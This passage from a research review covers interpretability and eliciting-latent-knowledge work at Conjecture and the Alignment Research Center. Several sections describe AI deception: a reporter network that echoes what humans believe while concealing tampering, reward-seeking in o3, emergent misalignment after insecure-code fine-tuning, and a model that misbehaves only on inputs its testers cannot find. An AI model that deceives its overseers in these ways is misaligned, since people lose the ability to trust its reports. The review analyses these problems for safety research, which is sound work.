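and its output is 3A + B. The lines *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 divide the possible inputs into four regions, each with its own formula:

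| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 1, *y* ≤ 2 | off | off | 0 |
| *x* > 1, *y* ≤ 2 | on | off | 3*x* − 3 |
| *x* ≤ 1, *y* > 2 | off | on | *y* − 2 |
| *x* > 1, *y* > 2 | on | on | 3*x* + *y* − 5 |

Within each region, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The input (2, 1.5) turns on only A. Doubling it gives (4, 3), which has the same direction but also turns on B, so whatever B detects now affects the output. Two units can produce fewer than four regions. If B also depended on *x* and turned on at *x* = 2, there would be only three, because B could never be on while A was off.

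A *polytope* is a flat-sided region like these in any number of dimensions. A layer of *n* units with two inputs can create at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 regions, which is 4 for two units and 211 for twenty. If the layer has at least as many inputs as units, the limit is 2ⁿ, which is over a million for twenty units. One InceptionV1 layer that the team examined has 40,768 inputs.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) already contained a proof that the inputs with the same on/off pattern form a convex polytope. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of only one unit, so the network usually treats their inputs in nearly the same way.

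### Three predictions about polytopes

The team's first prediction was that a direction with several meanings should pass through several regions that each have one meaning. The researchers grouped similar activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found that most groups had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, a string of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping also worked when they ignored the sizes of the activations and used only which units were on or off.

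This is the basis for the company's claim that multiple meanings are less of a problem at the level of polytopes. But it was a weak test of the polytope view because, as Black and colleagues noted, networks compute fairly smooth functions, so activations that are close enough together are likely to mean similar things whether or not that view is right.

The team also tested a stronger version of the idea, in which even the best directions would change meaning from one polytope to another. They used a standard method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 small and found that each had largely one meaning, which fit the older description in terms of directions rather well.

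For the second prediction, that boundaries should be denser between things with different meanings, the team compared pairs of images using

boundary density = (number of units in a different on/off state) / (distance between the activations).

The density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but highly statistically significant (*p* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The difference grew towards the network's output and did not appear in an untrained network.

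Training had evidently placed the boundaries in useful positions, but someone who believed in superposition could also have expected this, because overlapping directions interfere with one another and the units need thresholds to suppress the interference. The team gave this as one reason for its prediction.

The third and riskiest prediction was that the network would change its answer where the scaled activations crossed many boundaries. This should happen if polytopes explain why scaling up a direction eventually changes its meaning. The team found a dense shell of boundaries, but it lay about halfway between the original activations and zero. When the team scaled the activations up, the activations crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's answer still changed many times.

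Black and colleagues counted this as partial support. They thought the boundaries might mark the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, although they had predicted more than that. They weren't sure whether polytopes were worth the extra complexity.

Conjecture was blunter in November, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). It wanted interpretability research to let people do something they could not do before, and by that measure it judged the practical value of polytopes "negligible". It also thought it had spent too long polishing the paper. In this report's terms, the failed part of the third prediction weakened the idea, and the company then set it aside because nobody knew how to use it.

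### Looking for hidden directions

The team's next experiments studied directions again. If a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, methods that find at most one direction per dimension will miss most of them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a sparse autoencoder, which can find many more. In December 2022 they published the results as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

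For each list of activations, the autoencoder gives every learned direction a coefficient, usually zero, and adds up the directions in those amounts. Training minimises

reconstruction error + α × (sum of the coefficients),

where the penalty α encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at a time.

The researchers first generated synthetic data with known underlying directions. They chose twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and made each data point by adding up a few of them. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. After training, they matched each true direction to the closest learned one and averaged the similarities.

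The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. It worked over nearly a tenfold range of penalties, and even with up to eight times as many learned directions as true ones. This slightly surprised the team, because an autoencoder can reconstruct data well using the wrong directions, and does so if the penalty is too low.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that the autoencoders had found them. One sign was agreement between autoencoders of different sizes, which would be less likely if they had learned the wrong features. The researchers then trained autoencoders on a small six-layer language model. The results looked quite different from those on the invented data, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned different directions. The team could not tell whether it had found the model's real features.

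From these results it tentatively estimated that the model might have more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space, or about 390 per dimension. If so, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because people took it too seriously despite the warnings. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

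A reader's example shows a separate flaw in the penalty. Suppose the true coefficient is 2 and the autoencoder's estimate is *c*, with a loss of (2 − *c*)² + *c*. The loss is lowest at *c* = 1.5, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the coefficient even when its direction is exactly right.

### Reading the weights directly

Around the same time, Millidge and Black tried a quicker method that requires no training. A weight matrix M takes in one list of numbers and produces another. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into simple steps:

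M*x* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)*u*₂ + …

Each step measures how far the input *x* points along one direction, *v*, multiplies the result by a strength, σ, and writes it along another direction, *u*. Millidge and Black took such directions from GPT-2 models and looked up which words each one matched most closely. In the later layers of GPT-2-medium, they judged 70–80% of the 50 strongest directions highly interpretable. Deleting a direction mostly affected the model's predictions of related words.

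In the SVD work, the observation came before any theory, which makes it the least conceptual of Conjecture's projects. The method has two mathematical limits. SVD finds no more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so it cannot fully undo superposition. Also, when two singular values are equal, rotating their directions together gives an equally valid decomposition. Many of the singular values in one of the published examples were nearly equal, so the particular directions found there may not mean much.

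Other researchers continued this work. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Millidge and Black with noticing that SVD often yields interpretable directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses SVD to separate independent computations inside a single part of a language model. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) presents it as an alternative that takes less compute than sparse autoencoders.

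### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

By June 2023 Sharkey, Millidge and Braun had all left Conjecture. Because their code belonged to the company, outsiders rewrote it from scratch and published the new version. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that the outsiders reproduced the success on synthetic data. A researcher at Anthropic had also reproduced it.

Two teams then made the method work on real language models. Sharkey supervised one of them, which published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). On automated measures of interpretability, the learned features scored higher on average than single units or the directions found by several other methods. The other team, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer model with 512 units in the relevant layer and extracted up to 256 times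 as many features.

Neuroscientists had used sparse coding in the 1990s, and others had applied similar techniques to language models before Conjecture did. Conjecture's contribution was to show early on that a very simple version might be enough. Sharkey, the report's lead author, later guessed that it had sped up this research by between 0.1 and 4 months.

For a while, sparse autoencoders were among the most popular tools in interpretability. Then researchers began comparing them with simpler methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Linear probes did better and used little compute. The team decided to give fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority.

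Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, obtained similar results across a wider range of tasks. Simple methods could spot misleading correlations and poor-quality data about as well as autoencoders, which had at first seemed good at this. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, say they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

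One critic replied that these experiments mainly tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts. It might not, even if the autoencoder has found the concepts a network really uses. The objection is fair, because whether the features are useful is a separate question from whether the network uses them.

Evidence on the second question also worsened. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders get broadly similar quality scores on trained language models and on models with random weights. A random network has learned no concepts, so a good score cannot show that an autoencoder has found any.

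In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on data with known features, as Conjecture had in its first experiment, and found that they recovered only 9% of the features. Recovery depends on how researchers construct the data, so this doesn't prove that Conjecture's result was wrong. Sharkey and his colleagues had warned that their own data might have too little superposition and the wrong statistical structure. But the new result does show that success on one set of invented data is a poor guide to success on another, let alone on a real network.

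Disagreement between autoencoders also remains a problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one set of runs, using a hundredth of the baseline amount lowered the score on a probing test only from 0.805 to 0.756. But two autoencoders that perform similarly may have learned different features. If several quite different sets of features perform about equally well, researchers need some other reason to conclude that one of them is the set the network itself uses.

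Sharkey had anticipated part of this in his review of the report, where he wrote that autoencoders find separable directions, which are not necessarily the ones that matter to the network, and that they do not explain how the features interact. Some researchers still expect the method to improve. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls it humanity's best attempt so far at breaking down a language model's concepts, but admits that it had not helped their own research.

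These results have weakened the case for autoencoders more than the case for superposition, since a network might store overlapping concepts that current autoencoders fail to find. But supporters of superposition could use that defence against almost any negative result, so they need to say what a successful method would have to recover, preferably in a trained network whose features they know from some other source.

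### A simulator of characters

Conjecture's best-known conceptual work was *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. A language model trained to predict text needs to be able to imitate many kinds of speaker, because continuing a dialogue well requires producing what each speaker would say. The essay therefore distinguishes the model, which is the simulator, from the characters it produces, which janus called simulacra. A model can write a liar's words without wishing to deceive, much as a novelist can.

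The distinction helps people avoid the common mistake of treating a character's statements as the model's own. If a chatbot says that it wants to escape, it may be playing a character who wants to escape, and another prompt may produce a character who doesn't. But to be testable, the idea must also rule something out. Critics complained that the essay moved from this sensible distinction to much bolder claims without evidence, such as that a model playing a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent.

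Later experiments have made characters look more important. In 2025 researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI researchers then used sparse autoencoders to study models with this problem, and found a feature that was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. They could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adjusting this feature.

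These results fit the essay well, since training on one kind of bad behaviour seems to have made the models play a generally bad character. However, the experimenters were not testing the essay, and someone who thinks of a model as a single agent with adjustable traits could explain the same results as an increase in malice.

The reward-seeking found in o3 is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning may have given the model a goal of its own, or it may have made one character, an eager test-taker, appear more often. Unless supporters of the simulator view say in advance which behaviour would count against the second description, the view is compatible with either result. The experiments on personas have made the simulator view more useful for describing models, but they have not yet put it to a test it could fail.

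Conjecture did not provide one either. In the retrospective, it judged that the essay had probably sharpened many people's intuitions but had not helped more experienced researchers. It also regretted spending months on a single essay instead of looking for evidence that could settle disagreements. A follow-up post about the effects of RLHF needed a correction because a model it discussed had not been trained with RLHF.

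### The retrospective and the turn to cognitive emulation

In its retrospective of 23 November 2022, Conjecture said that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It said its epistemology team had mostly drawn attention to the hard problem without solving any of it. Refine, a programme meant to help independent researchers develop radically different ideas, had helped its five participants learn about the field but had not produced such ideas.

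The company had also spent months making its research easier for funders to understand. It now planned quicker experiments and less polished publications. By its own account, the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. A few weeks after this assessment of its first year, Conjecture published the autoencoder report, its most influential work up to then.

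In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new main direction in *Cognitive Emulation*. It proposed building systems that reason as people do, instead of ever larger systems that nobody understands. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. It could use any mixture of ordinary software and neural networks, without copying the brain, as long as its reasoning followed human steps and nothing unexpected happened underneath.

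The proposal used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. Designers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it. A company might, for example, break contract review into steps that a lawyer would recognise and use a small language model only for the steps that need one. A person could then inspect each result and see where an error came from. The approach was supposed to let developers predict the limits of a system's abilities before using it.

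Conjecture's litmus test was that cognitive emulations should be able to replace the humans in any arrangement that relies on people, without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. One could try this by giving the same cases to a team of lawyers and to the emulation, then comparing their mistakes as well as their success rates. In a stricter experiment, the designers would write down in advance which tasks the emulation could not do, then pay outsiders to try to make it do them.

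Neither experiment appears in the proposal. Conjecture left out most technical details because it feared helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes libraries of "AI macros" that would carry out human-level tasks under human supervision. It says the company knows of no other AI architecture that both limits a system's capabilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand. It invites readers to request a demonstration but reports no measurements.

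One difficulty with the idea is that the steps people can write down may be the easy part of a task, while most of the skill lies in judgments they can't explain. If a language model has to make those judgments, the difficult part stays inside the black box. Conjecture acknowledged that human intuition is partly "Magic" and that its systems would need some. An early experiment could have measured how much they would need.

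### The outside critique

In June 2023 two anonymous writers, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, published a long attack on Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They described its research as low in quality and said that even taken together it would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. They also said that its posts did not make clear what the writers assumed or how confident they were, and that the evidence looked cherry-picked. They found cognitive emulation extremely ambitious and almost impossible to assess with so few details.

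The critics also questioned the chief executive's trustworthiness, partly based on confidential sources that readers could not check. Conjecture called the post a hit piece that relied on outdated information. It agreed that its research output had been weak, noting that it had already said so publicly, but complained that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. They replied that there was little public information to engage with.

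In the comments, one researcher argued that it was unfair to judge a company looking for a rare big success by its early failures. The researcher knew several people who had changed their own research because of the work on autoencoders and weight matrices. The critics asked how anyone could evaluate an organisation with $10 million and about twenty staff if not by its output.

The defender had the stronger case on the autoencoders. The method was becoming central to the field, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper that Sharkey supervised. Later negative results about how well the method works don't vindicate the critics, because a workshop paper can be worth publishing even if its method eventually disappoints. The critics' complaint about cognitive emulation still stands, since a reader of the 2023 documents cannot tell what result would have made Conjecture abandon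 the approach.

### What drove the change?

The experiments gave the company some reason to change course. Polytopes had led to no practical method, and the autoencoder report suggested that interpreting a large model after training might be too expensive. The report called building models without superposition instead increasingly attractive. Cognitive emulation takes that idea much further. But the cost estimate came from the results that Sharkey later considered undertrained, and no experiment had shown that interpretability would fail. In November the company still planned to include interpretability in a unified agenda.

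Conjecture wrote in its retrospective that it would concentrate on one agenda instead of several because its funding was limited. The retrospective appeared less than two weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, which eliminated a major source of AI safety funding and one of the company's backers. Conjecture also wrote that it should have built products and sought venture capital earlier, and it had begun to assemble a product team. In early 2023 it released a transcription program, and the critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products.

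Commercial pressure can explain why Conjecture promised businesses reliable automation in its July introduction, but it doesn't account very well for the choice of cognitive emulation. A company that only wanted revenue could have built products on the most powerful model available, but Conjecture had chosen what it admitted was a slower path to general AI.

Conjecture's view of the future better explains that choice. The founders expected transformative AI soon, perhaps within a decade, and thought the leading companies were building it recklessly. They had at first dismissed coordination between AI developers as unrealistic, but changed their minds during 2022. Someone who interned there in the summer of 2023 concluded that the technical plan made sense only as part of a political one. If governments prevented anyone from building dangerous systems, a safer design would not need to be as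 powerful as those systems.

The founders' later work fits this account. In 2024 Leahy and Alfour helped write a long public argument against the race to superintelligence, and Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. Black moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he worked on tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves. Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research and continued to work on interpretability there. Apollo later took part in the o3 study.

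## The Alignment Research Center's work on finding out what a model knows

Unlike Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center started with pure theory. Its first technical report, in December 2021, contained no experiments, and its writers judged ideas by looking for counterexamples on paper. Other researchers studied the report's problem through experiments on language models, and the Center later ran its own experiments on a different question.

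### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and mechanical devices. One network predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm picks a sequence whose predicted images look good to people. But some sequences put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera after the real diamond is gone. To predict what the camera will show, the network may have had to work out that someone would tamper with it, but the image doesn't show the tampering. Christiano and his coauthors call this kind of information *latent knowledge* and ask how to train the network to report it.

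The obvious solution is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the network's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the network knows into an honest answer, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer.

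Suppose people label 10,000 cases and tampering fools them in 50. The reporter that imitates people matches all 10,000 labels, while the honest one matches only 9,950, so training favours the imitator. If the researchers remove the 50 bad labels, both reporters match all the remaining labels, and the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. The two give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and those are the cases where an honest answer matters.

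### Why it had to work in the worst case

Christiano and his co-authors looked for a solution by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a plausible network for which that training would produce the imitator. For example, if the builder suggests penalising complicated reporters, the breaker can reply that the network may represent the vault in terms so foreign to people that honest translation is more complicated than imitation. The proposal then fails, even if nobody knows how likely such a network is.

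The Center had two reasons for this severe standard. First, a method that works on today's models might depend on some feature that later models lack, and if a network knew more than people do, nobody could check its answers and notice that the method had stopped working. Second, finding a flaw on paper is quicker than running an experiment. Christiano published counterexamples to some proposals on 31 December 2021, 17 days after the Center announced the report.

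The planning algorithm is another reason to worry about rare failures. If a reporter wrongly approves one plan in 100,000 and the planner considers a million plans, it will come across about ten bad plans that look safe. Because the planner searches for plans that look good, it may well choose one.

The problem gave experimenters little to work on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes it as philosophically sensible but reports trouble turning it into concrete experiments on current models.

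### Looking for truth without labels

Human labels encourage imitation, so one way to avoid the problem is to train without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts and for all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋, and training minimises

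(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The researchers tried this on six models and ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they did not favour one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

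A second test was closer to the diamond problem. The researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model did not fall (it went from 82.1% to 83.8%), so the probe could still find correct answers that the model no longer gave.

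CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues picked whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to choose that in principle needs no labels.

### Banana, shed and Alice

A typical person's beliefs about cats are also consistent under negation, as is any other yes-or-no property of a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe with *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the CCS formula zero, the best possible score. The formula therefore can't distinguish truth from other properties, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters.

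The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They took a set of prompts about film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. After the words were added, their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

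In a more realistic version, the prompt said that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes mostly learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, which affected her view of texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion of those texts. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was less clear unless the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

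Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of the imitating reporter. The researchers expected later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates. They planted the distractions themselves, so the experiments don't show how often this happens with ordinary text. The experiments do show that training real networks can produce the problem the breaker described.

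*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by removing other prominent features from the activations before looking for truth. This helps if a distraction such as "Banana" stands out, but the method gives no reason to expect that what remains will be the model's knowledge rather than somebody's opinion.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Another approach was to build models with known hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a particular mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition set, for example, the models given "Bob" label a sum correct only if its first digit is one too high.

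The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only simple answers and have to rely on the probe for difficult ones that the model gets wrong. The probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to say, because with Alice the two are the same.

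They measured success with a score called AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. Then

gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling comes from a probe for Alice's correct answers and the floor from one that learned Bob's wrong ones. On average the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap. When the questions were not harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89%.

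In the middle layers, the best probes therefore mostly tracked the truth rather than what the model was going to say, though probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. CCS did less well, recovering 54% of the gap. It recovered only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including those that people supposedly couldn't label, even though its ability to use such questions was meant to be an advantage.

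Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded probe outputs across the layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose pattern of outputs was unusual. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. It did worse on the few sets of questions where the fine-tuning had barely changed the answers, which suggests that it was not just reacting to the name.

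These results are good for practical purposes, and they are evidence against the fear that probes will always follow a model's output. But the researchers knew all the answers, and the wrong answers came from light fine-tuning of a model that had probably already learned the right ones. The experiment did not test the case that worried the Center most, in which the model predicts a mistake that every human would make.

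### Secret words and hidden personas

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word did not appear in the training text or the prompt, so the model had to infer it.

The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations, partly with sparse autoencoders. Because questioning also worked, the experiment can't show that examining the activations was necessary. They called the experiment a proof of concept and recommended tests on more complex models.

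*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training an outside network to interpret the activations. The persona is meant to use the model's own internal states. The 2021 question still applies because the persona has to be trained, and one that learned to report what its trainers would conclude would pass any test they could grade.

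*MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability methods and tests them on quirky models, a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, and TruthfulQA, which Turner and Kurzeja came to distrust. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists it at 81.2% on 400 deception scenarios with a Llama model, against 67.3% for CCS. That would be a sizeable improvement, but about 75 answers would still be wrong, and the average doesn't show whether those errors are harmless or include cases like the stolen diamond.

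### Where the standard changed

As soon as experimenters took up the problem, they shifted from the worst case to the average. Burns and colleagues reported mean accuracy and called their work an initial step. They didn't claim to have met the Center's worst-case standard or discuss how far mean accuracy falls short of it.

Mallen and colleagues started explicitly from the Center's problem and described its aim as finding patterns that "robustly" track the truth. They said a method could be useful even if it was no more accurate than other sources, as long as it made different mistakes. This is sensible for combining several imperfect checks, but it is a much weaker requirement than the one in the 2021 report. They presented it as a practical advantage rather than a change of standard. Two of them worked at EleutherAI, whose *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still introduces the problem as the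 lack of any "surefire" way to learn what a model believes.

Farquhar and colleagues stayed closer to the original method by looking for cases in which CCS would fail, since one counterexample disproves a worst-case claim even if average performance is good. They proved that such cases were possible and built some.

### Estimating without looking

The Center itself took a new approach, based on the idea that if researchers could explain why a network behaves as it does, they could notice when the explanation stopped applying. In the vault example, the explanation for why the network predicts a picture of the diamond would normally involve the diamond. If the network one day predicted the same picture for a different reason, this would be a warning, even if nobody could say what the new reason was.

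A full proof about a large network is infeasible, so the Center wanted something weaker that an algorithm could still check. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a model does something dangerous only if two internal signals both switch on, and each does so on one input in a thousand. If the signals are independent, the probability of the dangerous behaviour is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A tester who ran the model on a million random inputs would still have a 37% chance of never seeing it. The heuristic estimate needs only the two separate probabilities, which the tester could measure roughly with a few thousand runs.

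The estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose someone examines the weights and finds that the first signal partly triggers the second, so that the second is on half the time when the first is. The probability then rises to 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. A good method should revise the estimate in response to such an argument. But someone could present only the connections that push the estimate in one direction. The paper's main open problem is to find a procedure that accepts good arguments without accepting misleading ones.

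*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that the true value was usually twice its estimate of 1%, it should have given 2% instead.

### The contest over rare outputs

The Center tested this approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), using three small language models with one, two and four layers. The researchers generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular token next. The tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only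 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate to account for the search. If the search makes the relevant inputs 100,000 times as common, each success counts as 1/100,000 of a success. A hundred successes in 1,000 runs would then give an estimate of one in a million.

The method closest to heuristic arguments, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. The first part from any run can then be paired with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A fourth, simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the highest token score and the target token's score.

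The researchers scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, so missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. They also adjusted each method's raw estimates with a fitted curve, partly because several methods often returned zero.

The two importance sampling methods performed best. The independence method came third, and the bell curve method was barely better than a constant guess, which is about as well as ordinary sampling could do. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models, and the one that accounted for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones.

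The Center's favoured approach did worse than importance sampling in its first test, in a setting the Center had designed. Wu and Hilton said so plainly but remained interested in the approach because importance sampling may fail in the worst case. It works only if the search can find an input that triggers the behaviour, which may be practically impossible for some behaviours. For example, SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, gives each output extremely rarely. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. A deceptive model might likewise misbehave only on inputs its testers can't produce.

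This makes rare-output estimation a compromise between the two standards. It estimates an average over inputs, but if every input the model might meet in use has at least a tiny probability of being included, a low enough estimate gives some information about the worst case. The experiment was still far from this, because it used random tokens as inputs and single tokens as "behaviours".

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new scoring rule for the same task and a method that breaks one rare event into a series of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million output might be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred.

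### Networks with a few hundred weights

After 2024 the Center's researchers moved to simpler networks and a new goal. They conjectured that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of computing, if given suitable hints about the network. They call this the *matching sampling principle*. In *competing with sampling*, a November 2025 progress report, Eric Neyman wrote that this goal was more concrete than the Center's earlier ones and had brought its fastest theoretical progress since he first worked there in 2022.

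In January 2026 the Center released a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes three that read a list of numbers and pick out the position of the second largest:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood; estimate roughly as efficient as sampling |
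| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions and found the network's formula in each, much as in the polytope example. From this they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach fails for the largest network.

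The researchers looked for meaningful units in that network instead. Five of its 16 hidden units tracked maximums, such as the largest number so far or the largest apart from one recent entry. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But most of the other eleven units had dense connections that they couldn't explain, and the partial explanation did not yield a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

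This is a stricter standard for understanding than most interpretability research uses. A plausible account of what five units do would often be publishable, but here the explanation has to predict a number and is judged against simply running the network. The Alignment Research Center said that matching sampling on most of its larger networks, the largest of which has 1,408 weights, would be a major breakthrough.

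### Success on random networks

The method does work on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights and tried to calculate their average output over random inputs without running any inputs through them.

When the input to a single ReLU, the on/off unit from Conjecture's polytope work, follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within 1% by sampling takes about 21,000 draws. The researchers did a similar calculation for whole layers. They tracked the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together and, in versions that need more compute, how far they depart from a bell curve. They then used each layer's results to calculate the next layer's.

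For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. When it had eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that many samples could detect, with a typical error below 30%.

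The Center's researchers state that their theorems hold "in the average case", meaning on average over networks with random weights. They list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems, and expect both to require information about how the networks were trained or chosen. Using their estimates to train a small network to copy another worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights of a partly trained network are no longer random.

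A random network has no knowledge to elicit, so the result is far from solving the diamond problem. It does answer the objection that no method could beat sampling on something as irregular as a neural network.

### What the Center now expects

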